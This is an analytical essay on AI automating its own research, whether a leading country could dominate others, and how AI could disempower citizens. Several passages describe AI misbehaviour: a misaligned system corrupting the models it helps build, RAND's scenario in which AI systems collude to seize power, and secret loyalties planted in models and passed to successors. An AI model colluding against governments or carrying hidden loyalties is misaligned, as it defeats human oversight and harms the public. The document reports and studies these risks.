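Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed figures on how much of its own research AI does. According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 per cent in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent. Anthropic says its model, Claude, "leads" this work, and it used its own models to make the ratings behind the figure. If those models gave higher ratings over time, the share would rise even if the research had not changed.

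The share of code a model writes is also a poor measure of its contribution to research. Noticing that an experiment is pointless contributes more than writing a thousand routine lines. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so review has become the bottleneck. Anthropic could let Claude review the code too, but its staff would then know less about what was going into the next model.

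Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that public tests can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so evidence has to come from inside the companies. In one comparison, they measured Claude's research decisions against those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Research judgement is more relevant to an intelligence explosion than the amount of code AI writes, although choosing well between next steps is easier than deciding what to work on for a year.

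OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. OpenAI has also said that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders grew a hundredfold in six months. That is good evidence that its staff find the coders useful, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research is going.

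Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They add that AI can do well on benchmarks without making people more productive. Coding agents could also spread quickly through a company while its models made little progress on the hardest research problems. Both companies' reports of growing use may therefore be accurate without showing that an intelligence explosion has begun.

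The companies report all these figures themselves, and they have mixed incentives. Reports of rapid automation impress investors but also invite regulation. Each company also chooses its own measures, so outsiders cannot compare them or tell whether a company has dropped an unflattering one.

### What outsiders found

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents' judgement, which the companies' figures mostly do not measure. They used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agent could not look up the findings. They gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional computing for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed what the agent wrote.

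The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed approaches much like the original researchers', then abandoned them after trying them on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They also asked other AI systems for feedback. In dozens of rounds, these systems never accepted a paper and found many of the faults that people later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both papers also broke the conference's rules on length.

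Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions and may have preferred their own approach. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who worked on the study, had already argued that AI is a normal technology. But people's preferences hardly explain the unspent money or the excess pages. A second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar results. Stronger models have appeared since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers and newer models.

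Chan and colleagues give a more encouraging example, an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop of a major conference. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this was one of three papers the system's developers had submitted. They also doubt that conference reviews are a reliable test. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the committees disagreed on whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. A developer could therefore submit many weak papers and announce the one that got through.

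Agents do much better on tasks with a clear score. Chan and colleagues report that agents have beaten human experts on one problem in AI safety research, and Kirgis and colleagues list similar successes in training small language models. The evidence fits Tadepalli's case in which AI is very efficient at part of the research but people still have to do the rest. The main uncertainty is how long people will still be needed to choose questions and recognise dead ends.

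### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, try to estimate whether AI already improves research enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. On their rough figures, making training 2.7 times as efficient takes about 2.7 times as much research effort and adds about 6.5 points to Epoch's Capabilities Index, their measure of AI capability. For progress to sustain itself, those 6.5 points would have to make research about 2.7 times as productive, or roughly 15 per cent more productive per point.

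Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much AI has contributed. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time there was little sign that AI made engineers faster. Staff at Anthropic have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent a point, well short of 15. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably overestimate their gains. In a METR survey, technical workers reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which works out at 2 to 4 per cent a point by the same calculation.

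However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the value of a point has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. Chan and colleagues also accept that the gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but they think newer systems are probably close. Better evidence would come from experiments that gave some research teams a newer model and others an older one, and compared their results.

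Even such experiments might not settle the matter. Ord shows that an acceleration in progress may not last, and that an explosion could still follow a slow period. The result depends on how the returns to research change at levels of capability that nobody has reached. Small errors in estimating r also matter a great deal when it is close to 1, and the available estimates have large errors.

### The warnings from inside

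Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor unaided would exist by the end of 2028. Even with that degree of automation, progress could fail to accelerate if compute or experiments held it back. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely one such acceleration was, a tripling by 2029 in the growth rate of effective compute, which counts better software as well as more chips. The median expert gave it a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predictions, gave it 8 per cent.

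Anthropic has described three possible paths, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Progress might stall, which the company thinks is unlikely. AI might keep making research more efficient while people choose the direction of the research, so that a firm of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. Or AI might completely take over its own improvement. Anthropic believes it is on the second path, but the paths look alike until people stop making the important decisions.

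Chan and colleagues want governments to act before it is clear whether AI can take over its developers' work. They cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long research projects by the middle of 2028, and they say full automation within the next few years deserves to be taken seriously. Their greatest concern is speed. AI might design viruses and vaccines equally fast, for example, but a virus spreads by itself, while people still have to make, transport and inject a vaccine. They also fear that researchers who leave the work to AI will lose the skill to spot its mistakes, and that a misaligned system could corrupt the models it helps to build. They add that a sudden lead might let one company or state escape the checks others place on it.

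They ask governments to consider making companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their software is improving, and what is slowing it down. Ord suggests adding generation times to these reports. The companies use their most advanced systems internally first, so without such reports, outsiders might learn of an acceleration only after it had produced much stronger models.

Senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic signed a warning about work their own companies are doing, which is some evidence that they believe it. It is weaker evidence that they are right, because people who work on a technology every day may overestimate its importance. Hinton and Bengio work for neither company, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is preliminary and sometimes mixed.

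In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what people did over the next year would have great consequences. Common Dreams reports that he thought coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities, and that he opposed any "handover" of society to AI. He posted this soon after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with Claude's help. Nobody had verified the proof. Even a correct proof would be stronger evidence of AI's ability in mathematics than of its ability to run its own research programme.

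Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang had not said Meta would slow down, or that the government should make it. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models while the United States negotiated with China. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein said there was no risk of superintelligence arriving. She thought the danger came from the people who control the technology.

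## Could the first country to build superintelligence dominate the rest?

If AI took over the research that improves AI, the country where this happened first might pull further ahead every month. Some strategists think such a lead could become a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines this as a country getting its way "across all levers of power" and being able to sustain that position indefinitely. No country has ever met that standard. Even while it alone had the atomic bomb, the United States could not keep the Soviet Union out of eastern Europe or stop it from building its own bomb.

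### The argument in four steps

Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He reasoned that the faster AI improves once it nears human ability, the likelier it is that one project will finish before any other gets close. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this to the rivalry between the United States and China in a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, then described the weapons that might do the dominating. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

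1. A small lead in AI grows into a large one.
2. The leading country turns its large lead into far better weapons or cyberattacks.
3. These defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents, so it can attack or threaten them without fear of an unacceptable reply.
4. It can then keep its position for as long as it likes.

The conclusion follows only if every step holds. If each step has an even chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the chance of lasting dominance is about 6 per cent. That is low, but a government would not ignore that chance of being permanently dominated by another country.

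Aschenbrenner was much more confident. He wrote that armed forces without superintelligence would be "hopelessly outclassed" within years, and that the advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). According to *AGI as National Security*, a set of notes on his essay, he thought superintelligence could compress a century of military research into a few years. He pointed to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a technological lead of 20 to 30 years gave the American-led coalition total dominance over Iraq. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war is evidence for the second step but has no bearing on the third.

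Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang share much of this reasoning but draw the opposite conclusion from Aschenbrenner, who wants the democracies to build superintelligence first. They expect that rivals would sabotage any country that tried, and want governments to plan on that basis.

### How much is a four-month lead worth?

The faster AI is improving, the larger the gap in capability that a lead of a few months produces. If capability doubles every four months, a country four months ahead has AI twice as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, the same lead amounts to four doublings, so the leader's AI is 16 times as capable.

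| Capability doubles every | Two-month lead | Four-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 4 times | 16 times | 4,096 times |

These figures assume that the follower makes the same progress as the leader, a fixed number of months later. A leader whose AI did most of the research might also lengthen its lead in months, a possibility that Patell and Guest call a compounding effect. But the leader's advantage could also shrink. If progress slowed from a doubling every month to one every four months, a fixed four-month lead would fall from a factor of 16 to a factor of 2, even if the follower did nothing to catch up. An intelligence explosion might therefore give its leader an enormous advantage only for as long as the explosion lasted.

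The earlier estimate puts the current American lead over China at two to three months. At a doubling every four months, that lead amounts to a factor of 1.4 to 1.7, so the first step of the argument depends almost entirely on much faster progress or a much longer lead.

It is also hard to say what "16 times as capable" would mean. On the rough figures from Cunningham and colleagues, training that is 16 times as efficient adds about 18 points to Epoch's Capabilities Index, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Any navy would rather have the newer model, but nobody expects that model to let a navy sink 16 ships for every one it loses. On METR's measure, a factor of 2 could mean that one model completes 32-hour tasks as reliably as the other completes 16-hour tasks, but neither this measure nor Epoch's index covers ships, trained crews or stocks of missiles.

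Suppose the leader's AI designs weapons 16 times as fast as its rival's. The leader designs a network of undersea sensors in one month, while the rival takes 16. Each country then needs three years to manufacture the sensors and lay them on the seabed. If both begin on the same day, the leader finishes after 37 months and the rival after 52. The leader therefore completes the whole project only about 1.4 times as fast, and the rival has three years to notice the cable ships and prepare a response. AI might speed up the factories and the ships too, but that would require the slow reorganisation described earlier.

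Unlike physical weapons, software doesn't have to be manufactured. A country could use a new cyberweapon the day its AI finished writing it, before any rival knew about it.

### Wonder weapons and systemic shifts

RAND researchers Jim Mitre and Joel Predd treat sudden and gradual gains in power as separate problems, and Mitre (2025) explained both to a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. The sudden gain would come from a "wonder weapon" that gives a decisive advantage to whoever has it first. Mitre's example is a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the victim unable to retaliate through its own computers. He asked the senators what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model that could supply, at the touch of a button, the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the best 1 per cent of human ones.

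A "systemic shift" comes from many changes at once, as armed forces adopt AI widely. It might favour hiding over finding, large numbers of cheap weapons over a few precise ones, or local commanders over headquarters. Mitre, citing Horowitz, says adoption matters more than invention, so a country could invent AGI and still fall behind in a systemic shift. The argument for a decisive strategic advantage depends on something closer to a wonder weapon, because a gradual shift gives rivals time to adapt.

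The consultancy NSI (2025), summarising a later talk by Mitre, reported that no wonder weapon existed at the time. Anthropic's flaw-finding model, Mythos, has since made a cyber wonder weapon more plausible. But disabling a country's ability to retaliate means breaking into thousands of systems, many not connected to the internet, and keeping them broken while their owners try to repair them.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage that such weapons might bring. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its opponents in most conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. They suggest that this dominance might come from cyberattacks on power and water supplies, devices that burn out electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, or better drones. A country with a "strategic monopoly" would not have to fear nuclear retaliation either, and its rivals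 would be at its mercy.

Subnuclear dominance would still transform world politics. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and most of the others depend on allies, distance or their neighbours' restraint for their security. The first country to build superintelligence might be able to coerce many of them while leaving Russia or China alone. Whether it could also dominate those two depends on what happens to their nuclear forces.

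### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

Nuclear deterrence depends on the second strike, a country's ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. To protect it, the largest nuclear powers spread their weapons among submarines, aircraft and land-based missiles, some of them on mobile launchers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could locate these launchers and make the ocean "transparent", leaving submarines nowhere to hide. A missile defence might then stop whatever survived. They also imagine a "fog of war machine" that would produce elaborate deceptions to confuse an enemy.

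James Fearon gives the fullest reply in a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Before nuclear weapons, he argues, a country had to defeat an enemy's army to reach and destroy its cities. North Korea now has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A weaker country can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. On this view, even an AI-driven economic boom would not let the United States invade North Korea.

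To escape this logic, a country would need to destroy its rival's weapons in one attack or stop them in flight. Fearon's main point is that such an attack would require thousands of uncertain steps to succeed together, and nobody could rehearse the whole thing. Suppose an attacker has to destroy 100 launchers and has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all of them is only 37 per cent. If the chance for each launcher is 99.9 per cent, the overall chance rises to 90 per cent, which still leaves one chance in ten of losing a city. A leader would also have to trust the 99.9 per cent figure, which would come from simulations whose assumptions no war had tested.

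The defender can also make the problem harder. Fearon cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who argues that a country could use so many decoys that no computer, however good, could sort them from the real targets in time. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, they could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of an enemy's navy. Officers could choose a route by tossing a coin, which no intelligence could predict from the information it had. Nuclear commanders could isolate their networks more strictly and use printed tables of random codes.

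Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence would be even harder to achieve. Missiles can change course unpredictably, carry decoys or come from orbit, and a bomb does not have to arrive by missile. Russia has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel a long way by itself, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. A desperate country might smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities in advance. Fearon points out that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs past the authorities, and that Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with drones it had smuggled deep into Russia.

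Somebody can always reply that superintelligence would detect the smugglers too. Fearon calls this kind of debate "Calvinball", after a game in a comic strip whose players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if AI may have any power that physics allows, no defence is possible, and there is little point in racing to build it because nobody could trust even their own government with it. He admits that AI capable of brainwashing a country's leaders would defeat his countermeasures, but says there might then be at least five worse problems than nuclear strategy.

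Fearon's argument is strongest against the idea that a leader could be confident of disarming a large nuclear power, but it has three weaknesses. One is that he treats the disarming attack and the missile defence separately, asking whether either could be nearly perfect. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a blog post by pimpale, notes that missile defence lets an attacker tolerate an imperfect first strike. Suppose the strike destroys 95 of 100 missiles, and the defence has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each of the other five. The chance that at least one gets through is 41 per cent. If the defence improves to 99 per cent, that chance falls to 5 per cent. A reckless leader might accept those odds, even though neither system is perfect.

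His countermeasures also take time, which favours the defender if the attacker has to build hardware, but favours the attacker if better software is enough. If software could find missile trucks in images that existing satellites already take, the defender would see nothing being built and might not know it had become vulnerable. The attacker could also test part of the system in peacetime by predicting where the trucks would be and checking, although it could not rehearse destroying them all at once.

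Finally, the measures for restoring deterrence could cause disaster. Smuggled bombs could go missing, and a missile that receives no instructions after launch cannot be recalled. Fearon accepts that restoring deterrence could bring new dangers. He also expects small or carelessly deployed arsenals to be more vulnerable than well-protected ones, so his confidence about Russia or the United States might not extend to every nuclear state.

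He more readily accepts that AI could change who wins a conventional war. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and China might use better targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that once both sides have AGI, defenders will gain more, because attackers have to cross open ground. If only one side could clear enemy spies from its own networks while disabling the enemy's communications, that could greatly help its conventional forces, at least for a while, but he does not know whether this is realistic.

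### Could the winner keep its lead?

If the leading country is four months ahead, a rival could still build its own superintelligence four months later unless the leading country uses that time to disarm it, frighten it into giving up, or cut off its chips and electricity. The leading country's government would have to decide whether to threaten a nuclear power with untested weapons, on the advice of an AI system it had had for only a few weeks. Governments usually hesitate, and if this one did, its advantage might run out.

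Theft could shorten the leader's lead further. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that laboratories cannot keep a well-resourced state from stealing their models with current cybersecurity. A rival that stole the leader's newest model, and had people who could run and improve it, would be behind only by the time since the theft. Aschenbrenner likewise wrote in *Situational Awareness* that American laboratories were handing the secrets of AGI to China's Communist Party "on a silver platter". He wanted the laboratories secured before the intelligence explosion began, because otherwise the American lead he hoped for would hardly exist.

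A stolen model needs chips to run on. If both countries ran the same model, the United States could run about five times as many copies, based on the figures for computing power given earlier. Theft would therefore remove the American lead in quality but leave a lead in quantity. That is probably less frightening, but having five times as many equally clever engineers would still be a great help. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether a fast follower would get most of the benefits of AI or never catch up for lack of compute.

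The need to manufacture weapons could delay the leading country as much as its followers. Fearon observes that a brilliant design for a swarm of drones becomes a weapon only after thousands of small decisions about production, training and who gives up what. The people making those decisions have conflicting interests, which a more intelligent machine cannot remove. He thinks AI may matter most militarily to a country that uses it to make its arms industry radically more efficient, and that achieving this will depend more on politics than on the AI.

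In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, doubts that there will be a single winner. He divides the competition into advanced models, computing infrastructure, influence over which technologies and standards the world uses, and the integration of AI into robots, vehicles, factories and weapons. A lead in one does not guarantee a lead in the others. The United States is ahead in compute and, by a narrowing margin, in models. China could end up ahead in cheap AI sold around the world and in AI built into machines, especially now that it can buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Kahl calls the likely result an "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which the two leading powers have different strengths.

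A believer in decisive advantage would say that Kahl is describing today's AI. A superintelligence could design better robots and chip factories, so a lead in models would eventually become a lead in everything. That may be right, but the leader has only months before its rival catches up, which may not be long enough. China's strength in manufacturing might even let it build what the superintelligence designed sooner than the country that had the superintelligence. Kahl's objection is therefore quite strong if the lead is four months, though it would be weak if the lead were ten years.

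The winner would also have to keep wanting to dominate. Patell and Guest note that a country's aims change when new officials take over or when power changes the existing ones. An American advantage would pass from one elected president to the next, and any of them might share it, waste it or use it against the country's own citizens. A dictatorship could pursue the same aim for longer, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might make such a regime unshakable. Permanent domination is therefore easier to imagine under a dictatorship, which most advocates of racing would dread.

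### RAND's eight futures

Pavel and colleagues, also at RAND, describe eight possible outcomes, sorted by who gains and by whether one developer leads or several stay close together. They tested and revised the outcomes in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers.

| Who gains | Several developers | One leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
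| Its adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Neither | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Nobody, because development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The New '90s is the scenario that comes closest to American domination. In it, foreign developers trail by more than a year in building AGI and by several years in using it. Pavel and colleagues have to assume that AI favours attackers, which leads Washington to take direct control of its development. They also have to assume that the United States depends little on other countries for what it needs, prevents adversaries from obtaining its models, and has AI that follows instructions. The sale of H200 chips and a gap of two or three months between American and foreign developers both make this scenario look less likely.

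Even then, America would fall short of a decisive strategic advantage. In the 1990s, the United States was far stronger than any other country, but Russia kept its nuclear weapons and China grew rich. American primacy shaped the world's trade and institutions but did not give the United States control over either country, and it did not last.

In Authoritarian Advantage, China comes out ahead without any wonder weapon. It adopts AI faster, sells surveillance systems and infrastructure to governments in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, and copes better with the disruption at home. Its leaders might also get more honest advice from AI than from subordinates, who are often too frightened to tell them the truth. Meanwhile, unemployment and disinformation weaken the United States, and its attempt to stop relying on Chinese manufacturing slows its growth. This is a systemic shift in Mitre's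 sense, and it could happen while the United States still had the best model.

Several of the other futures have no national winner. In Cold War 2, the United States and China end up with roughly equal AGI, and America loses its old edge. In The Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap, and criminals and companies get it along with states. In The AGI Coup, AI systems cooperate to take power from the governments that hurried to deploy them. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China acts against Taiwan because it fears permanent decline. This danger depends more on what Chinese leaders believe about AI than on what AI can do.

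Pavel and colleagues chose these futures for their impact rather than their likelihood, so the fact that two of the eight involve domination does not imply a one-in-four chance of it. They warn that interviewing mostly AI experts may have tilted the scenarios towards technical questions. Those experts generally disliked the idea of America simply winning or losing.

### What would change the odds?

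The argument for a decisive advantage would be stronger if the gap between the best laboratories and their followers grew as progress sped up. At present the gap seems small. Comparing unreleased models would be most informative, since a laboratory in the middle of an intelligence explosion might have good reasons not to release its newest system. Public rankings could therefore look stable until late in the process. Jacob Stokes warns in the CNAS report on superpowers and AGI that AGI's arrival might be neither a single event nor observable, in which case nobody would know for certain who was first.

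Evidence about security would matter almost as much. A lasting lead would become more plausible if skilled government hackers, with a laboratory's permission, tried for months to steal its model and failed. It would become less plausible if Chinese developers kept matching each new American model within a few months, by theft or by their own work.

For weapons, the key measure is the time from design to use. If an AI-designed sensor or missile went from first idea to large-scale deployment in months, that would undermine much of what Fearon and Kahl say about bottlenecks, but a better design that then spent six years in procurement would support them. In the cyber domain, strong evidence would be an attack that disabled a well-defended country's military networks and kept them disabled. A long list of newly discovered flaws would be much weaker evidence, particularly if the defenders get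 the list too.

A navy can test whether its submarines can stay hidden by hunting for them with its own AI and sensors. If it began to find its quiet submarines reliably, in exercises where the crews were trying to hide, that would seriously weaken the claim that deterrence will hold. The results would be secret, but outsiders might notice governments keeping submarines close to home, buying many more decoys or building new kinds of launcher. The new decoys and launchers would show that governments took the threat seriously, and would also make a disarming strike harder.

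## Could AI leave a state with no need of its citizens?

A state could use AI to grow stronger against its rivals while its own people lost their influence over it. Several writers argued in 2025 that this could happen even if AI systems did exactly what their owners wanted. Asking which country might dominate the rest misses this possibility because it treats each country as a single player.

A state needs people to pay taxes, run the economy, staff its offices, and serve as soldiers and police. These people can demand something in return because they can strike, emigrate, hide their income or refuse to fight. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence helped make states more responsive to their people. A government that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend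 political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. If AI generated the state's revenue and replaced workers, soldiers and police, citizens would have much less to bargain with.

### The intelligence curse

Economists use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly, and to have more poverty, than countries with more varied economies. A government funded by oil gains little from good schools, because they do not increase oil production. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI able to do nearly all human work would likewise leave the governments and companies that relied on it with little to gain from investing in people.

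In Drago and Laine's scenario, the process begins in offices, with an AI system that does a junior employee's work faster and better for $10,000 a year. At first, most firms would hire fewer beginners rather than sack anyone. As the systems improved, firms would cut jobs at higher levels too, for fear of competitors that had already done so. Income that used to go to workers would go to AI companies and the owners of chips, land and energy, and governments would come to depend on taxes from those businesses. Governments would then have no financial reason to educate people or keep them healthy. Drago and Laine accept that parents may always prefer a human teacher, but argue that the state would have no incentive to pay for the school.

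Drago and Laine argue that an economy could do without ordinary customers, because the owners would still want things, such as security or a colony on Mars, and companies could sell to one another and to states. In such an economy, a café chain would fail while an energy company prospered.

An invented budget shows how a government's incentives would change. Suppose it raises $100 billion a year, half of it from taxes on labour (income tax on wages and social security contributions). Company taxes bring in $12 billion, close to the 11.5 per cent average that Drago and Laine give for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. AI then halves the revenue from labour, and the government replaces the lost money by taxing companies that profit from AI.

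| Source of revenue | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on labour | $50 billion | $25 billion |
| Taxes on companies | $12 billion | $37 billion |
| Taxes on consumption and other things | $38 billion | $38 billion |

Before the change, a training programme that cost $4 billion a year and raised all wages by 10 per cent would have brought in an extra $5 billion in labour taxes. Afterwards, it would bring in $2.5 billion, less than it cost. A $4 billion subsidy for data centres that raised company profits by 10 per cent would have brought in only $1.2 billion before the change, but would bring in $3.7 billion after it, nearly paying for itself. A finance minister who cared only about revenue would drop the training and subsidise data centres.

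Few ministers care only about revenue, and people who supplied a quarter of the budget would still matter. Governments already listen to companies that supply 12 per cent, although a few companies can coordinate a threat to leave more easily than millions of workers can. But the table may overstate the revenue from consumption taxes, which depend on people still having money to spend. If people lived on government payments, these taxes would only recover money the state had paid out.

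A government could also respond to falling wages by taxing them more heavily, up to a limit. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing the output of AI models, gives a formula by economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that labour taxes can raise as a share of GDP. It is (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is capital's share of income and ε reflects how sensitive the taxable labour base is. If ε is 1, a fall in labour's share of income from 60 to 30 per cent lowers the maximum from 37.5 to about 23 per cent of GDP. A government that taxes well below the limit could therefore keep its labour revenue up for a while, at the workers' expense.

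### How good is the comparison with oil?

Drago and Laine suggest watching for budgets that look less like the OECD average and more like those of Norway, where oil supplies about 30 per cent of revenue, or Saudi Arabia, where it supplies 75 per cent. But countries that depend on natural resources have fared very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from them between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

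Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, explain the difference by arguing that autocrats spend on welfare when they think a revolt might otherwise remove them. Drago and Laine reply that AI would weaken this motive too, because surveillance could detect a revolt early and drones could defeat it.

Norway is the best counterexample. It has saved its oil money in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian, and ranks second in the world for human development. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. That is encouraging for the United States and Europe, though less so for China.

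But Norway still gets about 70 per cent of its revenue from other sources, and it needs Norwegians to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Norway shows that a democracy can survive a large income that doesn't come from its people's work, but no country has tested whether a democracy would survive having no use for that work.

Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. Drago and Laine point out that the Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth over $24 trillion, while almost three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But those minerals are still in the ground, and a long history of conflict would have kept the country poor anyway. Comparing AI to natural resources may also understate the danger. Oil runs out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries, and it cannot replace police officers, as AI might.

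### Gradual disempowerment

Drago and Laine worry that owners and officials could stop needing everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think owners and officials could lose control too, without any person or machine planning it. They describe how the economy, culture and the state could each come to depend less on people.

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and labour has received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. The economy mostly makes what people want because people earn the money and spend it. If AI did the work, less money would reach them, and production would follow their wants less closely. Firms would also let AI choose investments and suppliers, because waiting for human approval would make them slower than their rivals. In this account, people defer to machines to stay in business, whereas Kissinger feared they would do so out of habit or awe.

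Culture is a less obvious case. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined every community that adopted it tended to die out. AI systems can also write, pass on and respond to ideas, so a harmful idea might keep spreading even if it ruined the people who held it. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 and did little harm itself. People wrote about Sydney online, their writing became training data, and models from other companies now adopt the character after a few lines of prompting.

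Meanwhile, the state could replace clerks, soldiers and police with AI. Soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and a government that expects them to refuse may not give the order. AI could also draft laws so complex that people would need AI to understand them. Elections might continue, with politicians asking AI which laws to pass and what existing laws mean.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between the state and the economy can do damage just as easily as they can help a healthy one correct the other. A company that replaces its staff with AI may earn more and spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising. This may win it weaker rules and greater public acceptance, which make it easier to replace more people. If the government steps in and pays everybody an income, it protects them from poverty but gains power over them, because they would depend on its payments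 and it would no longer need their taxes.

The outcome might be what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably and are richer than today but decide little. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs, which could end in extinction without any attack on humanity.

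Competitive pressure on firms and governments is the most convincing part of this account, because it already exists. The claim that owners would lose control is more speculative. Owners who can still read the accounts, dismiss the managers and switch off the machines keep a good deal of power, so Kulveit and colleagues have to predict that AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for such oversight to have much effect. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A society that had stopped educating people and maintaining its infrastructure might find it hard to keep making advanced chips, at least until machines could run the whole supply chain.

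### A loyal machine workforce

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a faster route. Seizing a country has always required the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse. In August 1991 the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. A workforce of AI systems could carry out such orders instead.

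A head of state might have military and administrative systems built to obey him personally, regardless of the law. An insider at an AI company might train a secret loyalty into its models. The models could pass this loyalty on to the successors they helped to build, and it might become apparent only after the armed forces had come to rely on them. The leaders of one project might keep for themselves a system far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and cyberattacks. A company that had automated its own research would also have few employees left to notice or object.

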